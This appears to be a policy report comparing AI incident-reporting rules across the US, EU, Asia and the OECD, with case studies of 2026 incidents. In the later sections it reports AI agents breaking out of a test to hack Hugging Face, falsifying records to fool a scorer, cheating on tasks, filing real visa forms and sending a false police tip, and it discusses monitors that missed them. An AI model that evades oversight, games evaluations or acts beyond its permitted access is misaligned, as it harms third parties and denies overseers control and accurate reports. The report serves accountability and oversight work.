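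| Proposal | Main sponsor | Who would check models | What it could add after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Continuing outside evaluation, if the regulator requires it; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Mostly indirect, because developers would need approval before releasing a model |
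| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Liability for unintended actions that harm others; emergency orders to halt |

All three concentrate on the decision to release a model. MONITOR in particular would work like a licence. It could stop a dangerous model from reaching the public, but it might do little about a fault that appears in an update six months later. That would depend largely on whether the regulator treated a significant update as a new release. The regulator could do this and still approve some changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical AI.

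SAFE AI would do the most after release. If an agent damaged a third party's computers by doing something its developer never intended, the developer would be liable. This would give companies a financial reason to monitor their agents closely, and it would compensate victims, which no reporting law does. It might also make companies more afraid to write candid incident reports.

Cal OES learns about an incident when a developer decides that it qualifies. Government evaluators inside the companies could also question that decision if they had access to the logs. The draft would have these evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment.

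Of the three, only SAFE AI has any Republican backers, and so far it has one. If Congress passed it, the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once, but most of its measures would start 18 months later. A law enacted in March 2027 would take full effect in about September 2028. Until then, state deadlines and companies' promises would determine most of what the government learns about incidents.

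## What do other countries and international bodies ask for?

Few countries outside the European Union and the United States legally require companies to report AI failures after release. Of the countries below, Vietnam has the broadest duty. China requires reports of illegal content and serious cybersecurity incidents. South Korea requires the largest developers to monitor for incidents but doesn't require them to report each one. The OECD and the G7 offer shared definitions, forms and questionnaires, but companies don't have to use them.

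The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that at most seven (fewer than 30%) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looked for four things that a reporting duty needs: a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. Of the 27 provisions it found, many of them voluntary, 19 stated no consequence. Outside the EU, none placed a binding duty on AI providers that was already in force. The sample did not include Vietnam, China or the United States.

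| Country | Status | Who reports | Deadline | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | In force since 2026 | Providers, or deployers if the provider is unreachable | 72 hours or five working days | A government portal, which publishes penalties |
| China | In force | Generative AI providers; network operators | No fixed period for illegal content; one to four hours for most serious cybersecurity incidents | Authorities |
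| South Korea | In force, with most fines deferred | Developers of the largest models | No deadline for individual incidents | The science ministry; some companies also publish risk plans |
| Japan | Government procurement guideline in operation | Public bodies and their suppliers | None stated | Another part of government |
| India | In force | Online intermediaries, for certain offences | None stated | Authorities |
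| Brazil | In force, for courts only | Courts that use generative AI | 72 hours | Another public body |

### Vietnam's duty to report

Vietnam's AI law took effect on March 1, 2026. According to the government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident and report it promptly, a duty that, read literally, also applies to ordinary customers.

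Vietnam requires companies to report serious AI incidents under a decree that took effect in May. According to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, the provider must report, or the deployer if nobody can reach the provider. The provider has 72 hours after confirming an emergency or a loss of control, and five working days after confirming any other serious incident. It must then report on the remedy within 15 days of its first report.

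Under Vietnam's AI decree, the reporting deadline runs from when the company confirms the incident, so a slow investigation could delay the report. To prevent this, the decree requires companies to confirm an incident as soon as they have enough initial information. Filing a report is not an admission of fault. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), companies must also preserve the relevant logs, and the duty covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) reports that earlier drafts set tighter deadlines.

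It is less clear whether companies must report near misses. The law defines a serious incident as an event that causes significant harm or "poses a risk" of causing it, but Viet An Law's summary of the decree lists only events that have already done harm.

The portal for these reports opened on August 28, almost four months after the decree took effect. It also publishes the results of assessments and penalties, according to the government news site Báo Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). The law does not list incident reports among the items to publish. A patient might therefore learn that the authorities had punished the maker of a medical chatbot, but not how many similar incidents other companies had reported.

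### China, South Korea and other countries

China has separate rules for generative AI, AI content labels, human-like chatbots and agents. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers that discover illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers must also report users they catch using the service for illegal activities. Illegal content in China includes some political speech, so many of these reports may have little to do with safety.

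China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure must report incidents above a set level of seriousness within one hour, and most other network operators within four. An AI company would have to report a large enough data leak, but probably not bad medical advice from a chatbot that was otherwise working normally. Neither set of rules requires the authorities to publish the reports.

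South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, the same scale as California's threshold, must assess risks throughout the model's life and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They submit the results to the science minister, according to Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. But Schwab and colleagues found no channel for reporting serious incidents in either the act or its main decree. A developer could comply by showing the minister a good monitoring system without reporting each failure the system finds.

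A draft notice described by the law firm Baker Botts covers incident management and sets deadlines of months for submitting safety results, which is workable for a review of safety measures but too slow for an emergency. In the summer of 2026, the government was still consulting on a draft notice for these developers, and Schwab and colleagues thought it might close part of the gap.

South Korea is generally deferring investigations and fines under its AI Basic Act for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that companies using "high-impact" AI must post their risk plans, user protections and a contact on their websites. The companies don't have to publish any problems that occur.

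South Korea's financial regulator has gone further on near misses, but only through voluntary guidelines. It asks financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has happened or may happen.

Japan's reporting rules apply only to AI that the government buys or uses. A procurement guideline requires public bodies to report incidents to another part of government. Brazilian courts that use generative AI have a similar duty, with a deadline of 72 hours. A Brazilian bill that would cover AI more broadly has been before the legislature for over three years.

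In India, online intermediaries must report material that involves certain offences, and can lose their legal protection if they fail to act. Guidelines from the country's cybersecurity agency also list AI-assisted attacks among the events to report within six hours. India plans a national AI incident database that would attach no penalties to reports, to encourage companies to be more candid.

The United Kingdom has many AI rules and guidelines but no binding duty on AI companies to report serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues counted 44 British provisions in the areas they studied, and only two concerned incident reporting. One is a non-binding template for evaluating models, and the other is addressed to a public authority that is not yet operating.

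Countries that add AI to older reporting systems can start quickly, because the regulator already has staff and powers. But the events that trigger a report under those systems may not cover the harms AI causes. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of people may cause no data breach, outage or suspicious payment, so no one would have to report it. Across the 20 jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues also found no body responsible for combining reports from different providers. If five companies' models gave the same dangerous advice, each report could look like an isolated failure.

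### The OECD and G7 frameworks

The OECD defines an AI incident broadly but requires actual harm. The harm may result from a "series of events", so a slow decline can qualify. It may come from the "use" of a system as well as a malfunction, which includes a criminal using a chatbot that is working properly. A system may also cause harm "indirectly", for example when a doctor follows its bad advice.

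In 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria to help countries collect comparable reports of AI incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers how people were using the system, how independently it acted, and whether several AI systems were involved. It also covers whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether people had misused it or relied on it too much. The OECD intends the framework to serve as a global benchmark, but nobody is required to fill it in unless a government adopts it.

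The G7 reporting framework covers companies' practices rather than particular incidents. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to answer questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks* analysed submissions from 20 organisations. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that had pledged to take part.

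The companies' answers are of limited use for judging what happens after release. A company can say that it monitors its models and accepts user reports without saying how many reports it received or how long it took to respond. Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) found that preparing the answers was valuable to companies, and described the framework as broadly flexible. That flexibility makes the answers harder to compare. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's policy site, summarises recommendations for later rounds, including tighter guidance on open-ended questions and clearer evidence of what companies have done rather than what they intend to do.

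The OECD does not endorse or certify the companies it lists, but it encourages them to update their answers every year. It launched a second version on May 28, 2026, to attract more small and medium-sized companies (OECD, 2026). Broader participation would be welcome, but readers would learn more from a few required figures on incidents and response times.

### Public incident databases

Anyone can search several collections of AI incidents without waiting for a regulator to publish its reports. Two independent collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, accept submissions from the public. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. The OECD's monitor looks for incidents in news stories from reputable outlets.

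These databases are valuable because companies don't choose what goes into them. But Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that they hold only what someone has reported publicly or volunteered. Journalists are more likely to cover a famous company, a death or a bizarre mistake than a hiring tool that ranks some applicants too low, and those applicants may never know it happened. The records also tend to lack the logs and technical details needed to establish a cause.

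The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Like a rise in aviation safety reports, this may reflect more harm, more use or just more reporting, in this case by journalists. The figures are better evidence that certain kinds of failure happen than of how often they do.

### Why the counts cannot be added up

Sidhu and colleagues compared the main definitions, classifications and reporting forms and found disagreements at every stage. The most important disagreement is over whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC include them, the OECD and the EU's AI Act do not, and California includes only certain kinds of deception by a model.

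Suppose a hospital's AI tool recommends ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner for six patients. A pharmacist notices before anyone takes the drug, and the hospital turns the tool off for a day. A local newspaper reports the story a month later.

| Definition | Is it an incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | No, it is a hazard | Nobody suffered harm |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | It includes "near harm" |
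| AIAAIC | Yes, once the newspaper reports it | The event must become public, cause a disruption or similar trouble, and at least potentially cause harm |

Adding the totals from these sources would count some events twice and mix near misses with deaths. Someone would first have to match the records event by event, then apply one definition and one counting method to all of them.

Leaving out near misses would make incident totals easier to compare but would discard useful warnings. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, and that banking rules treat them as data for managing risk. Regulators could collect reports of both incidents and near misses and publish separate totals.

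Classifications also differ, with some sorting incidents by cause, such as biased training data, and others by the resulting harm, such as financial loss. Sidhu and colleagues reasonably see this as less of a problem, because one record can carry several labels, such as one for cause and another for harm. However, nobody has applied any one classification to the whole AI Incident Database, so a count of its incidents in a single category may cover only the labelled records.

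The reporting forms collect different facts. The European Commission asks for product and software version numbers, while CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has proposed a form that collects documents such as system cards. The Commission asks mainly about affected users, but the OECD also asks about other groups, such as children and trade unions. The Commission's form does not specify whether an incident's end date is when engineers fix the system or when the harm stops.

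### A proposed common form

Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that companies, users and others could send to an outside body. They could report early, add details later, and mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The last column shows what the hospital might write in its first report.

| Part | What the form asks | The hospital's first report |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Initial, follow-up or final, with an ID to link them | Initial |
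| Reporter | Name, organisation and role | The pharmacist, for the deployer |
| Timeline | When the incident began, when someone detected it, and when the system returned to normal | Start unknown; detected March 3; not yet back to normal |
| Description | What the system did, without explaining why | Recommended ten times the correct dose |
| System | Model and version, intended and actual use, autonomy, connected tools, safeguards | Dosing tool, version 4.2; a pharmacist checks each dose |
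| Impact | Who or what was affected, type of harm, number of people, cost | Six patients, none of whom took the drug |
| Causes | Suspected technical, human and organisational factors | Possibly a mix-up of units after an update |

The form would make reports much easier to combine, especially because it defines the end date as the date the system returns to normal. But it requires the reporter's name, which could discourage employees who fear for their jobs. It also requires the model version, which a hospital may not know if its supplier updates the model without notice.

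The form also requires a type of harm but has no option for harm that someone prevented, so the pharmacist would have to report a near miss as "other". It has no field for how often people used the system, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from the reports alone.

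## Did the reporting rules catch the incidents of 2026?

The reporting rules caught few of the AI incidents of 2026 and brought none of the best-known ones to public attention. According to GovAI, the public learned of those from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into, and developers' own disclosures. Many of the incidents happened while a company was training or testing a model, so duties that begin at release were poorly suited to them.

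### What happened, and who found out when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and meant to keep them off the internet, but they reached it anyway. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

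Hugging Face noticed the incident first. It alerted the authorities before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and it told the public on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 an internal alert led OpenAI staff to the agents, and a day later they connected them to the Hugging Face incident.

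OpenAI had already missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the same kind of test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

The incident at RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, took much longer to become public. On September 11, independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that the company could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

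Anthropic disclosed its own cases on October 9. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police (Hoefer gives the dates).

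| | Hugging Face | RubyGems | Visa applications | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | July 11–13 | May | May and August | July |
| Developer detects it | July 19; makes the connection on July 20 | No public date | No public date | Late September |
| Notice to those affected | July 20 | No public date | Anthropic told the US government; no public date | Early October |
| Report to authorities | OpenAI told the EU, apparently by July 21 | No formal EU report by September 18 | As above, since the government was the affected party | As above, since the police were the affected party |
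| Publication | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI | September 11, by outside researchers | October 9, by Anthropic | October 9, by Anthropic |

The Philadelphia police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A rule giving developers 15 days from discovery to report would have changed little, because Anthropic could have met the deadline and the police would still have heard in October. The police would have heard sooner only if better monitoring had detected the tip earlier.

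It can also be hard to decide when a company has discovered an incident. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to OpenAI's agents, counting from the June 27 alert would have made the report due on July 12, in the middle of the break-in. Counting from July 20 would have made it due on August 4.

### California's threshold

California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

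Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and none occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), it would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

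Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about testing was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were unsure about the condition on deception, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the condition requiring a higher risk of catastrophe was the hardest to meet.

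More detailed evidence about deception came out 16 days after Snow spoke. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all small-scale. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

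Lawyers could argue at length about whether fooling a company's software counts as deceiving the company, and a developer should not have to settle that question before submitting a four-item form. Arnold and Llerena likewise argue, more generally, that officials need reports to find out whether an incident shows a new danger, and that the law therefore should not require proof of the danger before reporting.

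New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the result would probably be the same under their laws. Cal OES defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law does not aim to capture every security breach at an AI company. That principle is reasonable, but this was the first publicly known cyberattack that AI agents carried out on another company without anyone telling them to. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation.

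### What the EU received

The EU's rules worked better in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI notified the AI Office, and an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported their incidents before they became public. Anthropic's was a separate case that summer, in which a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. If the official was right, OpenAI told the EU within about a day of connecting its agents with the Hugging Face break-in, well within the code of practice's five-day limit.

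OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems case by September 18, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv, though the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company. The lack of a report doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the law. If its version is right, nothing serious happened. Even if the researchers are right that the agents tried to exploit a flaw, an attempt that harms nobody is a near miss, which the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly.

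News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident to the EU. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and left about 18,000 posts there for one another over two months. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites confirmation from Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) also cites his confirmation, on September 7, that a report had arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv still described the case as unreported.

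OpenAI probably did file a report, since Regnier spoke for the body that would have received it. He would not say when it arrived, though, and the Act requires reports "without undue delay". TNW, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

| Case | EU rules | California's SB 53 | Federal definition of a "control incident" (voluntary) |
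|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI reported it, though lawyers dispute the duty | Not reportable, according to Cal OES | Yes |
| RubyGems | No formal report by September 18; duty doubtful without serious harm | Very unlikely | Probably, if the researchers are right |
| German wiki | Probably reported, at an unknown date | Not covered, according to Mission Local | Yes |
| Visa applications | Duty very unlikely, as no serious harm followed | Very unlikely | Probably |
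| False police tip | Duty very unlikely, as no serious harm followed | Very unlikely | Probably |

The federal definition fits these cases best because it depends on what the agent did, not on how much damage followed. But NIST and its partner agencies published it only in mid-October, after all five cases.

### The argument over unreleased models

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether it applies when a model escapes from a test that its developer thought was contained.

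Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the break-in outside the reporting rules. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving the model. Herbosch and co-author Hannes Bastians also consider the break-in reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

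The argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol is sound but limited, because Greenblatt estimates that the model accounted for only about 5% of the activity. If OpenAI had tested only the research model, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same attack, but the duty to report it would have been far more doubtful.

The Commission gave MLex (2026) a broader answer, saying that a company's internal use of a model, including testing, might count as placing the model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. One of the Act's recitals supports this view, since its exemption for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. But recitals only help to interpret a law, and the Commission's answer leaves companies unsure whether to file a report. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the answer did not give enough legal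 certainty. He thinks the Act would need changing if the exemption turned out to cover such cases.

Uuk told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is the most sensible reading of the Act's purpose, but a court may follow the wording instead, so an amendment would be safer.

Even if the duty applies, some of the Commission's strongest powers would not help much. On September 11 Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall takes a product away from customers, so it does nothing about a research model that only the developer can use. For such a model, the Commission would have to rely on fines and orders to reduce risk.

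So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. In August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic came after the documents they had volunteered were judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk reports that the Commission questioned both companies again in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

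The question about numbers is telling. If companies had been reporting every incident, the Commission would already have the count.

### What the two investigations added

On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face incident, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report on their outside investigation. Both reports are far longer than anything the reporting laws would have made public.

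OpenAI's account gave the dates of the missed warnings and partly explained why the agents persisted. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This suggests that the commercial product is much safer than the tested setup, though the figure comes from a test that OpenAI designed after the event.

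OpenAI had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning, but had not used it on these tests. The company calculates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, an advantage no monitor would have had in July. Küsters adds that spotting bad behaviour in one record is much easier than raising useful alerts across millions. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false.

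Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the account left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. Without them, outsiders cannot judge how hard the researchers pushed the agents to succeed. The account also did not explain why the June alert failed to stop the test. OpenAI is separately reviewing its response to such warnings.

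METR's outside investigation corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) initially described the incident in July as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR's team found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up their message board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, while some refused to take part.

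The difference matters for prevention because a company that thought its agents were looking for answers might just hide the answers better, which would not have stopped agents that already had them.

METR's team could investigate only what OpenAI had agreed to. Three people worked at the company for a total of six days. OpenAI limited the investigation to events from June 26 to July 13, although the trouble had started in May and continued until July 19. The investigation excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, though METR said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no removal was important to its conclusions.

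METR also depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this had influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction, but stood by its conclusions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the think tank Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but that what OpenAI knew, and when, remained an open question. An investigator who needs the company's permission is badly placed to answer that question, and California's attorney general may be better able to do so.

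### A study of 480 incidents

These few cases attracted attention because they were unusual. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) provides a broader test by comparing 480 incidents with the monitoring and reporting provisions of the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

The study started with all 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned monitoring or accountability after release, excluding scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. A program then searched the news reports and other data on each incident for signs that a company had met each provision. It counted words such as "recall" or "suspension" as evidence that the company had withdrawn the system.

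| Evidence in the public record | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No sign of the monitoring that the AI Act describes | 77.1% |
| No sign of a serious-incident report, where the provision was relevant | 82.9% |
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system | 57.5% |
| Too little information to judge compliance with the GDPR, where it applied | 92.2% |
| First detected by internal monitoring | 5.0% |

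Of the 24 incidents that internal monitoring detected, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring provision, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that journalists, users and other outsiders found.

This gap is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers treated the method of detection as one sign of compliance. Incidents that internal monitoring caught were therefore likely to count as compliant from the start. The researchers do warn that the sample is small and that companies that monitor themselves may be better run in other ways.

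The figure for missing reports may include incidents that companies reported in full, because reports under the AI Act are confidential and might never appear in the news. The figures also don't show that companies broke the law, since the Act did not exist in 2020, most of its duties for high-risk systems have not started, and the NIST framework is voluntary. The database contains few failures that companies noticed and fixed quietly, which makes detection by outsiders look more common than it is.

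The study gives fairly good evidence that the public can rarely tell whether anyone was monitoring a system that failed. It also fits the pattern of 2026, when Hugging Face and independent researchers exposed failures that OpenAI had missed or not disclosed.

### GovAI's recommendations and their costs

In September GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara with seven recommendations for the American state laws and the EU's rules. The table compares each recommendation with the incidents of 2026.

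| Recommendation | What it might have changed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Require reports of near misses | A report on RubyGems, even if the agents only attempted an attack | Many more reports to write and read |
| 2. Include training, testing and internal use | No argument about whether Hugging Face's attacker was on the market | Officials would hold sensitive details of unreleased models |
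| 3. Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI could not have set the limits of the inquiry alone | Skilled staff, computing and access |
| 4. Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face might not have spent days investigating an unknown attacker | Technical work, and escaped agents may hide their origin |
| 5. Specify which data developers must keep | Possibly a clear answer about what happened at RubyGems | Storage, and privacy risks if the logs contain users' data |
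| 6. Try safe harbours for early, candid reports | Perhaps an earlier report about the German wiki | Weaker penalties for careless companies |
| 7. Require plans to fix faults, check them and share lessons | Other developers could have checked for the same weakness sooner | Officials' time, and some loss of commercial secrecy |

Extending the reporting rules to internal use would probably do the most good for the least money. It would add no new kind of paperwork, and it would keep companies and regulators from repeating the same legal argument after every escape. Arnold and Llerena add that developers use their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards than in their products.

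Reporting near misses could create an unmanageable workload. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack involved tens of thousands of agents, many of which tried to cheat. A law that required a report for each agent could have produced hundreds of reports about one event. Legislators would need to let a company group related behaviour and report minor cases together. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most events and, for urgent ones, a short notice followed by details once the company has dealt with the problem.

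Independent investigation costs even more. METR's team spent up to 18 person-days at OpenAI, plus the time to analyse the data and write the report, and used free computing worth about $400,000. Forty investigations of that size would take up to 720 person-days on site and $16 million in computing. METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR proposes that companies log all such incidents but submit only the most serious to a deeper investigation, which seems the right balance.

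Legal exposure is the harder problem. California's attorney general opened an investigation after OpenAI's disclosures, and Anthropic faced criticism from the police and a warning from the White House after its own. Companies may conclude they should have said less. Arnold and Llerena note that under a mostly voluntary system, developers that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't.

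A safe harbour could reduce that penalty for candour, but it should be limited. If OpenAI had reported the June 27 alert promptly, a good rule might have protected it from a fine for what the report revealed. The rule should not have protected the decision to keep the test running or taken away Hugging Face's right to sue. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which is sensible because nobody yet knows whether AI companies would report more if they had this protection.

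Safe harbours also do little when a company thinks it has nothing to report. OpenAI says its agents did nothing harmful at RubyGems, so protection from punishment would give it no reason to file a report. Only a broader definition of an incident, along with logs that an investigator could examine, would settle the matter. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar gap in laws that tie reporting to a company's own risk assessments. Without minimum standards for those assessments, a company could avoid reporting by assessing its risks superficially.

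### Open models and smaller developers

All the incidents above involved two of the largest AI developers, but similar failures could happen at companies that none of these laws cover. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes this as more worrying than the Hugging Face attack.

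They argue that thresholds based on computing power, like California's, are a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. They would instead look at how independently the agent acts, where people use it, and which tools it can operate. A small model with access to a hospital's prescription system could do more damage than a much larger one that only answers questions.

Open-weight models create a further gap because their developers cannot see what happens after someone downloads them. Suppose the shoe shop runs its stock-ordering agent on an open model on its own computer. If the agent raises its own spending limit and starts placing orders through a supplier's accounts, the model's developer will get no logs or alert. Only the shop or the supplier could report it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, including the businesses that build and use agents.

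There is a good case for including small companies, but it does not justify giving a shoe shop the same duties as OpenAI. The Toronto worm was a research demonstration, and the lack of known incidents like it at small companies may mean either that such incidents are rare or that nobody is looking. A large developer can assign a team to write a root-cause analysis, but a shop with four employees would probably ignore a rule that required one.

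A lighter duty could apply to anyone whose agent takes serious unauthorised action against another organisation, whatever the size of the model. They would save the logs, warn the affected organisation and send a one-page notice to a public body, which could investigate the worst cases itself. Matias and Zhang also call for shared infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and for common standards, because the notices are useful together only if they describe the same things in the same way. Criminals wouldn't report themselves, but the notices could show whether the same open model was failing at many small companies at once.
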